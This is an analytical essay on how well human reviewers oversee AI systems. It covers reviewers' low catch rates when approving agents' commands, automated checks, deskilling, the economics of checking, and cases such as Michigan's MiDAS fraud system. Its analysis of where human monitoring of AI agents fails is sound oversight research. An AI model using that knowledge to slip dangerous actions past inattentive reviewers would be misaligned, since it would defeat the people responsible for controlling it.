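Amazon takes a similar view of manual approval. Eric Brandwine, one of its senior security engineers, said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that Amazon sells services for running agents and would benefit if customers stopped checking every step. The same is true of Anthropic. Their commercial interest is a good reason to want independent tests, but a catch rate of 13.6% is still worrying.

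### Skill loss in colonoscopy

Critics of AI often cite *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) as evidence of skill loss. The study covered 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced a program that marks possible growths on the screen, and a random schedule determined which days it was on. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the program arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

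The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, so the additional growths they missed may mostly have been less dangerous.

The clinics changed in other ways at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, said that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors with an average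 of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

Another figure in the study supports his caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with AI, which was also below the 28.4% they found before AI was introduced. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered the rates both with and without AI. But skill loss could also explain both declines, if the AI made up for only part of it.

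In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors might be reallocating their skills. If a program reliably spots growths, a doctor may spend less effort on this and more on examining hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to remove. That could benefit patients while the program is on but endanger them when it is off or wrong. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

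A Norwegian study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
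|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only clear change was that less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Most of their apparent gain afterwards disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did only a few colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Both results could be right if AI makes doctors less vigilant but they recover after they stop using it. The Norwegian study is weaker evidence about experienced doctors who depend on AI, because the program didn't improve the results of those in the study, and they may have paid little attention to it. The study could also have missed a modest decline.

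AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better results in later colonoscopies among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six doctors. None of these studies followed people who had used AI for most of their careers, which is the situation that worried Bainbridge.

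### How well the remedies work

Mitchell and colleagues list many methods for keeping reviewers alert and skilled, including breaks, rotation between tasks and planted errors. They draw on earlier research for many of these methods, but did not test them on people who supervise agents. The evidence for the main methods is uneven.

**Judging before seeing the AI's answer** has produced mixed results. Green cited experiments in which it helped, but it did not help in the heart-sound study, and in Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who judged first scored slightly lower than those who had the AI from the start. It also gives the reviewer practice and the employer a record of her own judgment, which is needed to work out whether she adds anything. Measurement and training are better reasons to use it than as a safeguard.

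Planting errors is a good way to measure how often reviewers catch them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest. If every flag had led to a change that either fixed a wrong rating or made a correct one wrong, their review would have improved the ratings overall only if the AI was right less than about 81% of the time. But the experts rarely changed their own ratings, even when they recognised that the AI's were wrong.

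There is less evidence that planting errors makes people catch more of them. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A reviewer who expects planted errors might likewise reject more correct answers. An employer can reduce this risk by planting few errors and telling the reviewer afterwards which ones she missed. The test may still overstate how well she catches mistakes in her normal work, because planting errors makes mistakes more common than usual.

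**Asking for fewer but more important approvals** has better support. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a reviewer who gets tired about every action can be less safe than asking her about a few. Anthropic's figures show how this could happen. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous commands when fresh and 5% when tired. If a filter kept her fresh by sending her only a few commands, including at least 30% of the dangerous ones, she would stop more dangerous commands than a tired reviewer who saw everything. But even with a perfect filter, she would stop only 17% of them. Reducing the number of requests is therefore not enough unless reviewers also examine each one more carefully.

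Reviewers may pay closer attention when they are asked about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Many of those rejections probably reflect what users wanted rather than mistakes they caught, but the higher rate suggests that people read the plans. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that developers could show which actions can be undone and reserve the strongest warnings for those that can't.

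**Independent information** supplies what the machine leaves out, and it is the remedy most likely to remain useful as machines improve. In the chest X-ray experiment, the patient's history helped radiologists more than the AI's predictions did. Mahdavi (2026) reports that cardiologists who disagreed with an AI mainly blamed its inability to consider the patient's history and other illnesses. Their explanation is plausible, though it doesn't show that they were right to disagree. For AI agents, the equivalent would be a separate program that shows which files a command will change. Researchers still need to test how many more mistakes people catch with such information.

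**Practice without AI** is an old idea. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or train on a simulator if that was impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods with the AI switched off, and separate audits of doctors' work with and without it. But the Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived, and their detection rate without it still fell. If AI caused the decline, this much practice was not enough to prevent it. Practice with feedback on missed growths might work better, but nobody in these studies tested it.

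The automated check in Anthropic's experiment caught far more than any of these remedies is likely to add. Where a program can recognise a dangerous action, an employer would do better to let it block the action than to rely on a person to notice. People are then left to catch the mistakes that neither the agent nor the check can recognise, which is much like the leftover tasks Bainbridge described.

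### The catch rates of trained professionals

Defenders of human review can reply that experiments underestimate trained professionals. A doctor who works with one program for months can learn where it fails, particularly if she finds out later what was wrong with her patients. Some of the evidence supports them. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, the most experienced physicians were the most accurate with the AI's help. Medical students and the least experienced physicians were the most likely to follow its mistakes. Experience also helped in the mammography experiment, though it left the best group with a low catch rate:

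| Reviewers | Wrong answers they caught |
|---|---|
| Paid testers approving commands (Anthropic) | 14% |
| Inexperienced radiologists reading mammograms (Sánchez) | 20% |
| Experts checking ratings of teaching videos (*EduPanel*) | 44% |
| Very experienced radiologists reading mammograms (Sánchez) | 46% |
| Physicians and students classifying heart sounds, last block (Schlicker and colleagues) | 58% |

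The tasks differ too much for a fair ranking. For example, the physicians classifying heart sounds could have caught half the errors by guessing, but the radiologists could not. All of these reviewers, however, were checking errors that researchers had made up, and none had worked with the system for long.

Experience in a real workplace does not always come with feedback. An employee who approves a machine's rejections of job applicants will probably never learn which ones were wrong, so after years of practice she may have learned only that approving the machine's answers causes no trouble. The reply is therefore strongest for jobs where the person who made a decision soon finds out whether it was right.

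To settle the question, an employer would need to measure how often reviewers catch the machine's mistakes during ordinary work. It could start by recording reviewers' first and final decisions, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends for clinicians. Independent experts would then have to establish the right answer for a random sample of cases, including those where the reviewer and the machine agreed. Checking only the disagreements would miss the mistakes that the reviewer had accepted.

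Measuring a catch rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 machine errors. If the machine is wrong in 1 case out of 100, experts would have to examine about 10,000 cases to find that many. Planting errors would greatly reduce the number of cases needed, but the employer would have to model them on the machine's real mistakes and check that reviewers handled planted and real errors the same way. The employer could then give quick feedback to a randomly chosen group of reviewers and, after several months, compare their catch rates and false-override rates with those of their colleagues.

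If a machine is 99% accurate and its reviewers wrongly change 1 in 200 of its correct answers, then by the override condition they have to catch about half of its errors just to match the accuracy of the machine alone. If professionals with feedback caught clearly more than half, the reply would be right for their job. The very experienced radiologists came close to that rate, but on a test where nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong.

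## What checking costs and whether employers will keep paying for it

A reviewer can improve a machine's decisions and still cost more than she saves. Her employer pays for the time she spends on every case, including those the machine got right, and she may not try very hard if she knows the machine is usually right. Both problems tend to grow as machines improve.

### Decision authority and effort

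People often work harder at a decision when it is theirs to make. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) asked when this extra effort gives an employer a reason to leave a person in charge, even if a machine would choose better.

Suppose a manager and a program are both trying to fill a job. The program has a probability *E* of identifying the best applicant for the employer. The manager has a probability *e* of finding out how good the applicants are, and she can raise *e* with more effort. Her favourite may not be the employer's, since she might prefer someone who is pleasant to work with. The employer's favourite is worth 1 to the employer and β to the manager, while the manager's favourite is worth 1 to her and α to the employer. The closer α and β are to 1, the more the manager and the employer agree. If neither the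 manager nor the program finds anyone, the job stays open, which is worth 0 to both the manager and the employer.

If the manager has authority, she hires her favourite when she has found one and otherwise accepts the program's choice. If the program has authority, its choice stands whenever it has one, and hers counts only when it doesn't. On average the employer gets:

manager decides: *e*α + (1 − *e*)*E*

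program decides: *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α

Suppose effort *e* reduces the manager's payoff by *e*²/2. If she decides, finding her favourite candidate gains her 1, minus the β she would have received anyway if the program had made a suggestion, so she chooses *e* = 1 − β*E*. If the program decides, her search matters only when the program finds nobody, so she chooses *e* = 1 − *E*. She works at least as hard when she decides as when the program does, and in both cases she works less as the program improves.

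With α = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the results are:

| Program's capability (*E*) | Her effort if she decides | Employer gets | Her effort if the program decides | Employer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no program) | 1.00 | 0.800 | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.720 | 0.60 | 0.688 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.740 | 0.40 | 0.728 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.765 | 0.30 | 0.772 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.845 | 0.10 | 0.908 |

(These figures come directly from the payoffs, because the paper's shortcut formula for this kind of case appears to have a ratio upside down.)

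At *E* = 0.6 the manager should decide, even though the program's choice is better for the employer whenever both have a choice to offer. Taking authority away from her would cut her effort from 0.7 to 0.4, and the employer would lose more from her reduced effort than it gained from the program's better choices. Once *E* passes two-thirds, the program should decide. Athey told Miller (2020) that an employer might want to "let humans be in charge because that motivates them to pay attention".

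A mediocre program can discourage more effort than it replaces. The employer in this example would get 0.8 with no program, and needs a program with an *E* above 0.75 to do better. The example exaggerates the point because it assumes that a manager without a program always finds her favourite, which no real manager does. It also leaves out the manager's salary, which would make the program more attractive if it were counted.

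### Why an employer might want a worse AI

If better programs make people lazy, an employer may prefer a worse one. Athey and colleagues describe two ways to do this. An "unreliable AI" makes the final decision, but the employer leaves it less capable than it could be, so that staff keep working on the cases it can't resolve. With an "antagonistic AI", a person makes the final decision, and the employer picks a program whose suggestions that person dislikes. Miller gives the example of a hiring manager who favours people who look like her. A program trained on her past decisions would copy her taste, so she could relax. An unbiased program would push her to read every application to make a case for her favourites, but it wouldn't make her hiring any fairer.

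Both remedies seem wasteful when the employer could change the order of work instead. In the model, the manager decides how hard to work before she knows whether the program has found anyone. If the employer ran the program first and gave her only the jobs it had failed to fill, she could not rely on it and would make a full effort. With *E* = 0.6, the employer would get 0.6 from the program and 0.4 × 0.8 from the manager, or 0.92 in total. That is more than the 0.74 it gets when she decides every case, and a better program would always raise the total.

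This is selective automation, and it works only if the program can detect its own failures. The model assumes it can, but when Shi and colleagues tried to route questions by confidence, they found that real programs often can't. An employer could also reward staff for correct decisions, an option Athey and colleagues leave out to focus on authority.

### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* proposes and tests a simpler explanation of how better AI can make decisions worse. Suppose a recruiter can always find the right answer by reading carefully, and she values a right answer ten times as much as avoiding that effort. She will read carefully only if the program's answer has less than a 90% chance of being right. If every answer has an 85% chance, she reads everything and makes no mistakes. If her employer switches to a program whose answers each have a 92%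 chance, she stops reading, and 8% of her decisions are wrong.

For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, most of them American, at their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each read 44 job applications and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international test of adults' skills, so he knew how good each applicant was at mathematics. He randomly assigned each recruiter one of three programs or none, and told those with a program how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback. He analysed their decisions on the other 32, excluding 19 people who failed an attention check.

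| Program | Program alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Stronger | 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Almost perfect | over 99% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

(The figures for recruiters with a program adjust for differences between the groups.)

Recruiters with the weaker program did slightly better than those with the stronger one, but the one-point gap could easily be due to chance. On a ten-point scale that also counted how confident they were in each decision, the gap was larger and on the border of statistical significance. The difference in time was much clearer, with recruiters spending about 50% longer on each application when they had the weaker program than when they had the stronger one. Those with the stronger program took about as long as those with none, so it is not clear that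 a good program made anyone lazier than they would have been without one.

In Dell'Acqua's results, recruiters with the good AI did about 2 points better than those with no AI, though the true difference could be zero. Ethan Mollick, in a popular book that Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*, writes that they made worse decisions than those with no AI, which the data don't support.

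An employer who wanted accurate decisions had no reason to buy the weaker program, because the stronger one alone would have been right 85% of the time, about 10 percentage points more often than recruiters using either program. Dell'Acqua's simple model leads to a different conclusion because it assumes that a recruiter who tries hard is always right, but these recruiters were right less than three-quarters of the time without help. A weaker program is worth having only if it prompts people to contribute something that the stronger one lacks.

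Recruiters using the almost perfect program made their results worse by overruling it. They followed its advice only about 85% of the time, although they knew it was right in more than 99% of cases, and they were wrong nearly every time they departed from it. The more experienced recruiters gained 11 points from the program and the less experienced gained 17, presumably because experienced people were more willing to overrule it.

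### The cost-of-checking condition

Even a diligent reviewer may not be worth what she costs. Let *a* again be the probability that the machine is right and *h* the reviewer's catch rate. If an uncaught error costs the employer *L* and a check costs *c*, then, ignoring false overrides, the check pays only if

(1 − *a*) × *h* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an insurer loses $1,000 from each wrong decision, pays $20 in wages for each check, and has a reviewer who catches half of the machine's mistakes. If the machine is right 90% of the time, a check saves $50 on average, so the insurer should check every claim. If the machine is right 99% of the time, a check saves $5 on average, and the insurer would pay $4,000 in wages for every $1,000 mistake the reviewer caught, so it should check none. Checks cost more than they save once the machine is right more than 96% of the time.

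The reviewer may also override correct answers, which makes this worse. If she does so for 1% of the 99%-accurate machine's correct answers, at the same $1,000 each, her new mistakes cost the insurer about $10 per claim. That is twice what she saves, so the insurer would lose money on her reviews even if she worked for free.

If a mistake would cost $100,000, though, the same check is worth $500 even with the 99% machine. The insurer could check only the claims where a mistake would cost it more than $4,000. It could also check a random 1 in 50 of the others to find out whether the machine was getting worse, at an average cost of 40 cents per claim.

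This calculation can serve claimants badly because *L* is the employer's loss, not theirs. Suppose wrongly rejecting a claim costs the claimant $10,000 in repairs but costs the insurer only $1,000 on average, because few people sue. With the 99% machine, a check is worth $50 to claimants and $5 to the insurer. Since the check costs $20, the insurer will skip it, even though it is worth more than twice that to claimants.

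### Work that takes longer to read

The condition treats *c* as fixed, but a check costs more when there is more to read. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measure AI by its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On new and harder tasks it now reaches up to 27 hours, and it doubles about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, though the horizons could be off by a factor of more than two.

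Suppose a person can check a task in a tenth of the time she would need to do it. A one-hour task would take her six minutes to check, and a 27-hour task almost three hours. Checking the longer task would still take far less time than doing it herself, and she could hardly skip the check, since the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. But if several agents each finish a task like that every day, she can't check them all.

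Anthropic's staff are already close to this position. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, employees' AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half the working week, and the whole week if the agents' output doubled again.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the share of the staff's interactive Claude sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. This is a share of sessions rather than working time, so it doesn't mean that people spend a fifth of their week on supervision. Agents spent about 80% of the time in those sessions waiting for a person. This suggests that human attention is scarce, though an agent that waits overnight for an answer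 costs very little.

Reading less of the code has not obviously made it worse. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents at the same rate as code written by people. The comparison is limited because engineers chose when to start using agents, and unnoticed mistakes don't get reversed. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the agents. But if the code is as good, Anthropic's engineers would have little reason to read more of it.

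### How much people delegate

A worker who does a task with an AI step by step checks the work along the way. If she hands over the whole task, she has to decide separately whether to check the result. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 classed about half of conversations in the Claude app as automation, where the user hands over a task, compared with 77% of business use through Anthropic's programming interface. Businesses that build Claude into their own software are more likely to want a finished result than a conversation.

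More recent evidence covers mainly programmers and suggests that they delegate more than they used to. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* reports that 132 Anthropic engineers surveyed in August 2025 said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the company's production code. The two figures measure different things, because an engineer can watch closely while Claude writes all of her code. An Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent found that the agent was taking on more complex and more valuable work.

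Most programmers still let agents work alone only briefly. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the typical stretch of work without a person stayed at about 45 seconds. Only the longest stretches, about one in a thousand, grew quickly, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Few people were delegating long tasks then, but models have improved a great deal since.

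### The race between doing and checking

Christian Catalini, an economist at MIT, expects checking to become the main limit on what AI can contribute. In his model, as MIT Sloan describes it, the cost of automating a task is falling fast, while the cost of having a person verify the result hardly falls because people can't read or think much faster than before. The amount of work that machines can produce but no one can afford to verify therefore grows.

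Catalini told MIT Sloan that calls to limit AI to augmenting people are unlikely to survive competition, and that investing in tools that monitor AI's output and bring people back in when needed would be more realistic. The insurer's calculation supports him. If a rival saves $20 per claim by dropping a check worth $5 to it, an insurer that keeps the check has to charge more or earn less. Competition would also remove checks worth more than $20 to claimants, which is an argument for regulation.

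Other economists think scarce checking benefits workers. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude can produce an overview of research in minutes, but that its value depends on the user's skill in evaluating it. He also said that Claude struggled most with the most complex tasks, which makes human oversight more valuable there. Under the cost condition, he is right as long as *a* is low for those tasks and the user can tell good work from bad. However, he said this in January 2026, and the tasks on which models struggle have changed since then.

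The main weakness of Catalini's argument is that verification does not always need a person. A machine can check some kinds of work at almost no cost, regardless of length.

### When a machine checks the proof

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the inputs that make the zeta function equal zero, which govern how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long. At five seconds a line, a mathematician would need almost 12 working years to read it once, and would surely miss mistakes. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks they describe in *Lean verification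 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed the result with computer checks, which he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Such quick checks were possible because the proof was in Lean, a language in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it looks. People therefore have to trust the kernel instead of the author, and they can reduce the risk that the kernel is wrong by running independent checkers on the same proof.

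People still had to make sure that the theorem Lean had checked was the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones at the negative even numbers, have a real part of one half. Suppose someone had defined the zeta function only for inputs with a real part above 1, where a simple infinite sum gives its value. The function has no zeros there, so the hypothesis would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a short proof that was irrelevant to the real problem. To rule out such errors, a person has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, and confirm that the proof adds no assumptions. The text they have to read is a tiny part of the 17 million lines, and mathematicians had written and examined many of the definitions years earlier.

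A check of this kind catches nearly all the errors it covers and costs very little to repeat. Much of the human work happens only once. If an insurer spent $10,000 writing and testing a program that checks payments against policy terms, and used it on 100,000 claims, the program would cost 10 cents per claim. By the cost condition, it would be worth running even with the 99% machine.

But such a program could not tell whether a storm or years of neglect had damaged the customer's roof. Few jobs have a definition of success as exact as a mathematical theorem. Software comes closest, but even there a program can pass all its tests and still do something its users didn't want.

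AI also improves fastest on tasks where answers can be checked automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has clearly accelerated in programming and mathematics, and notes that companies can train models on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers. AI is further behind on tasks that need judgement. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human checking is therefore likely to stay valuable longest in open-ended work.

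### What review work does to pay

The cost condition also limits what a reviewer can earn. An employer that counts only errors won't pay more for a check than the check is worth to it. At $50 an hour, a reviewer can spend up to an hour on a check worth $50, but only six minutes on one worth $5. If she catches fewer mistakes in six minutes than she would in an hour, the check is worth even less than $5. In the O-ring model, automation makes a worker more valuable because the product would fail without her. That doesn't protect a reviewer whose employer can manage without her by accepting a few more errors.

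Translation agencies have for years asked translators to correct machine drafts, a task known as post-editing, and usually pay less per word for it than for new translation. Suppose a translator earns $300 a day by translating 2,500 words at 12 cents each. If an agency offers her 6 cents a word for post-editing, she has to edit 5,000 words a day to earn the same.

She may manage that if the draft is good and she reads only the translation, but she may not if she compares every sentence with the original, which she must do to find fluent sentences that mean the wrong thing. When she is paid by the word, she bears the cost of careful checking while the agency's client gets the benefit. This very likely lowers catch rates. An agency could instead pay by the hour or add a bonus for serious errors found, but it would then bear the cost itself.

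In a survey published in 2024 by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. Translators with bad news may have been more likely to answer. *Lost in Translation* (2025), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, found in employment data that translator jobs in the United States had grown more slowly in areas where people used Google Translate more. Neither result shows how much of the effect comes from lower pay for editing and how much from customers who no longer hire a translator at all.

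Reviewers can also make their own work less valuable. When a translator corrects a machine's draft, the agency can keep the correction and use it to improve the next draft. The machine may then not repeat the mistake, which is good for customers but lowers the value of the translator's next check.

### Who trains the next reviewers

Translators who can spot subtle mistakes usually learned to do so by translating thousands of ordinary texts, the kind that agencies now give to machines. The same may be happening in software. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of junior people among Anthropic's new technical staff fell from 27% to 9%, and that managers now look more for autonomy and judgement than for specific technical skills. Anthropic is unusual, though, and its reputation lets it hire almost anyone it wants.

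Anthropic's customers describe something similar, however. Its *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who reported few layoffs but less hiring. Reduced hiring is easier on current staff than layoffs, but it mainly affects people looking for their first job. Interviews can't establish how much of the reduction was due to AI, and companies that buy Claude are not typical employers.

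A single employer has little reason to train beginners to supervise machines. If it pays a beginner for three years to do work a machine could do, a competitor can hire her in the fourth. Employers might all be better off if everyone trained beginners, but each saves money by leaving the training to others. Professions have handled this before, for example by requiring doctors to practice under supervision for years before working alone, and by using public money to pay for part of that training. An employer could also train beginners on old cases with known answers, which would cost less than giving them live work. It is not yet known whether people learn to catch a strong machine's mistakes this way.

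### Liability and customers

Defenders of human review can reasonably answer the cost condition by pointing out that *L* includes more than the direct cost of a mistake. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The sum was only a few hundred dollars, but the ruling makes it harder for a company to blame its software. A company that expects to pay for every mistake, as well as for lawyers and bad publicity, will keep checking for longer.

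Liability gives a company a reason to avoid mistakes, but the company will use a human reviewer only if that is the cheapest way to avoid them. If a machine is 99.9% accurate and a reviewer catches half of its errors, a $20 check is worth paying for only when a mistake costs the company more than $40,000. For smaller losses, the company could buy insurance or pay compensation. The insurer might insist on human review at first, but it would have no reason to do so once it found from its own records that review made no difference to claims.

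Laws that require a person to be involved are a more dependable source of work, because they apply whether or not checking saves the employer money. The Platform Work Directive requires this for decisions about couriers' accounts. A 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, required health providers that use machine translation for critical texts to have a qualified human translator review the result. A mistranslated dose can kill someone, so review may be worth the cost even if errors are rare.

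Customers can keep people employed too. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. A year later, its chief executive admitted that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human. But these customers wanted someone to talk to, not someone to check the assistant's answers before they received them. The 81% of Americans who told Quinnipiac they wanted both AI and a human to read their scans did want a checker, but the pollsters didn't ask what they would pay for one.

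Liability, law and customers cannot ensure that the reviewer has time to do the job. A hospital that must have a translator review every letter to its patients could pay her for two minutes on each. That would satisfy an inspector who counted signatures, and patients would probably feel reassured. To find out whether patients were safer, the inspector would have to plant errors in some letters and count how many the translator caught.

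## What happened where machine verdicts could not easily be overturned

When nobody inside an organisation catches a machine's mistake, the person it harms has to notice it and persuade someone to correct it. Official reviews and court records show what happened to people accused of benefit fraud by software and to drivers who lost their accounts. For patients whose insurers refused to pay, much is still only alleged. Professional tennis and baseball also let machines settle disputes, and players have mostly accepted the verdicts.

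### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. MiDAS identified suspicious claims, decided whether they were fraudulent and set penalties, in most cases without any employee's involvement. State law allowed a penalty of four times the overpayment, so someone overpaid by $1,000 could owe $5,000. The accused could appeal to an administrative law judge. But the state auditor found that the agency had not notified people properly, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

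Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports that the computer alone had made 40,195 of the findings, and that the agency reversed 85% of them. Investigators had handled the other 22,589 after the computer flagged them, and the agency reversed 44% of those. The Associated Press (2017) reported a 93% error rate among 22,427 computer-only findings from an earlier stage of the review.

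The agency said that most of the people it cleared of fraud had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS had treated their overpayments as fraud.

Part of the problem was missing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a fault in importing records into the $47 million system, which often led it to accuse people based on incomplete information.

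Investigators also made many mistakes, often because they relied on a bad method. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reported, about halfway through the review of their cases, that 72% of the reversals involved wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter. Suppose a cook earned $650 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaged over all 13 weeks, her $3,900 comes to $300 a week, so she appears to have hidden wages in every week she claimed. Even a careful investigator would confirm the computer's mistake if he accepted the average.

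The US Department of Labor later banned this method. The agency then reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some of the people it cleared may have been working. Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. Investigators' findings were reversed less often than the computer's, but the computer may have sent them the cases where fraud was more likely.

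The agency finished its review in August 2017, almost four years after MiDAS started, and began refunding $20.8 million. Claimants had sued in 2015, but the Michigan Supreme Court did not rule until July 2022, in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), that they could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The Court of Claims gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

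The agency itself said that errors in the system had led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that the settlement covered only people who had been forced to pay, or had lost tax refunds, without a chance to defend themselves. That left just over 3,000 people, according to Pitt Law's *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*. Many of the others had never paid their penalties. The claimants' lawyer told Bridge Michigan that everyone eligible would recover more than they had lost (*Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*). Some claimants had waited ten years for the state to pay.

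### Denials by health insurers

In the best-known American lawsuit over an insurer's use of AI, the two sides disagree about whether the AI made any decisions. The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises their allegation that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to deny care that the patients' insurance covered, of the kind older people need after leaving hospital, such as a nursing home stay. The families allege that the program overrode doctors' decisions, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

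UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* said the program is only a guide to what care a patient may need, and coverage decisions follow the rules of Medicare (the public insurance for older Americans) and the terms of the patient's plan.

The complaint alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. If both figures are right, patients appealed about 20 of every 10,000 denials and about 18 were shown to be wrong, while the other 9,980 were never reviewed. The program may make many mistakes, as the families claim, but proving how many would require reviewing the denials that no one appealed.

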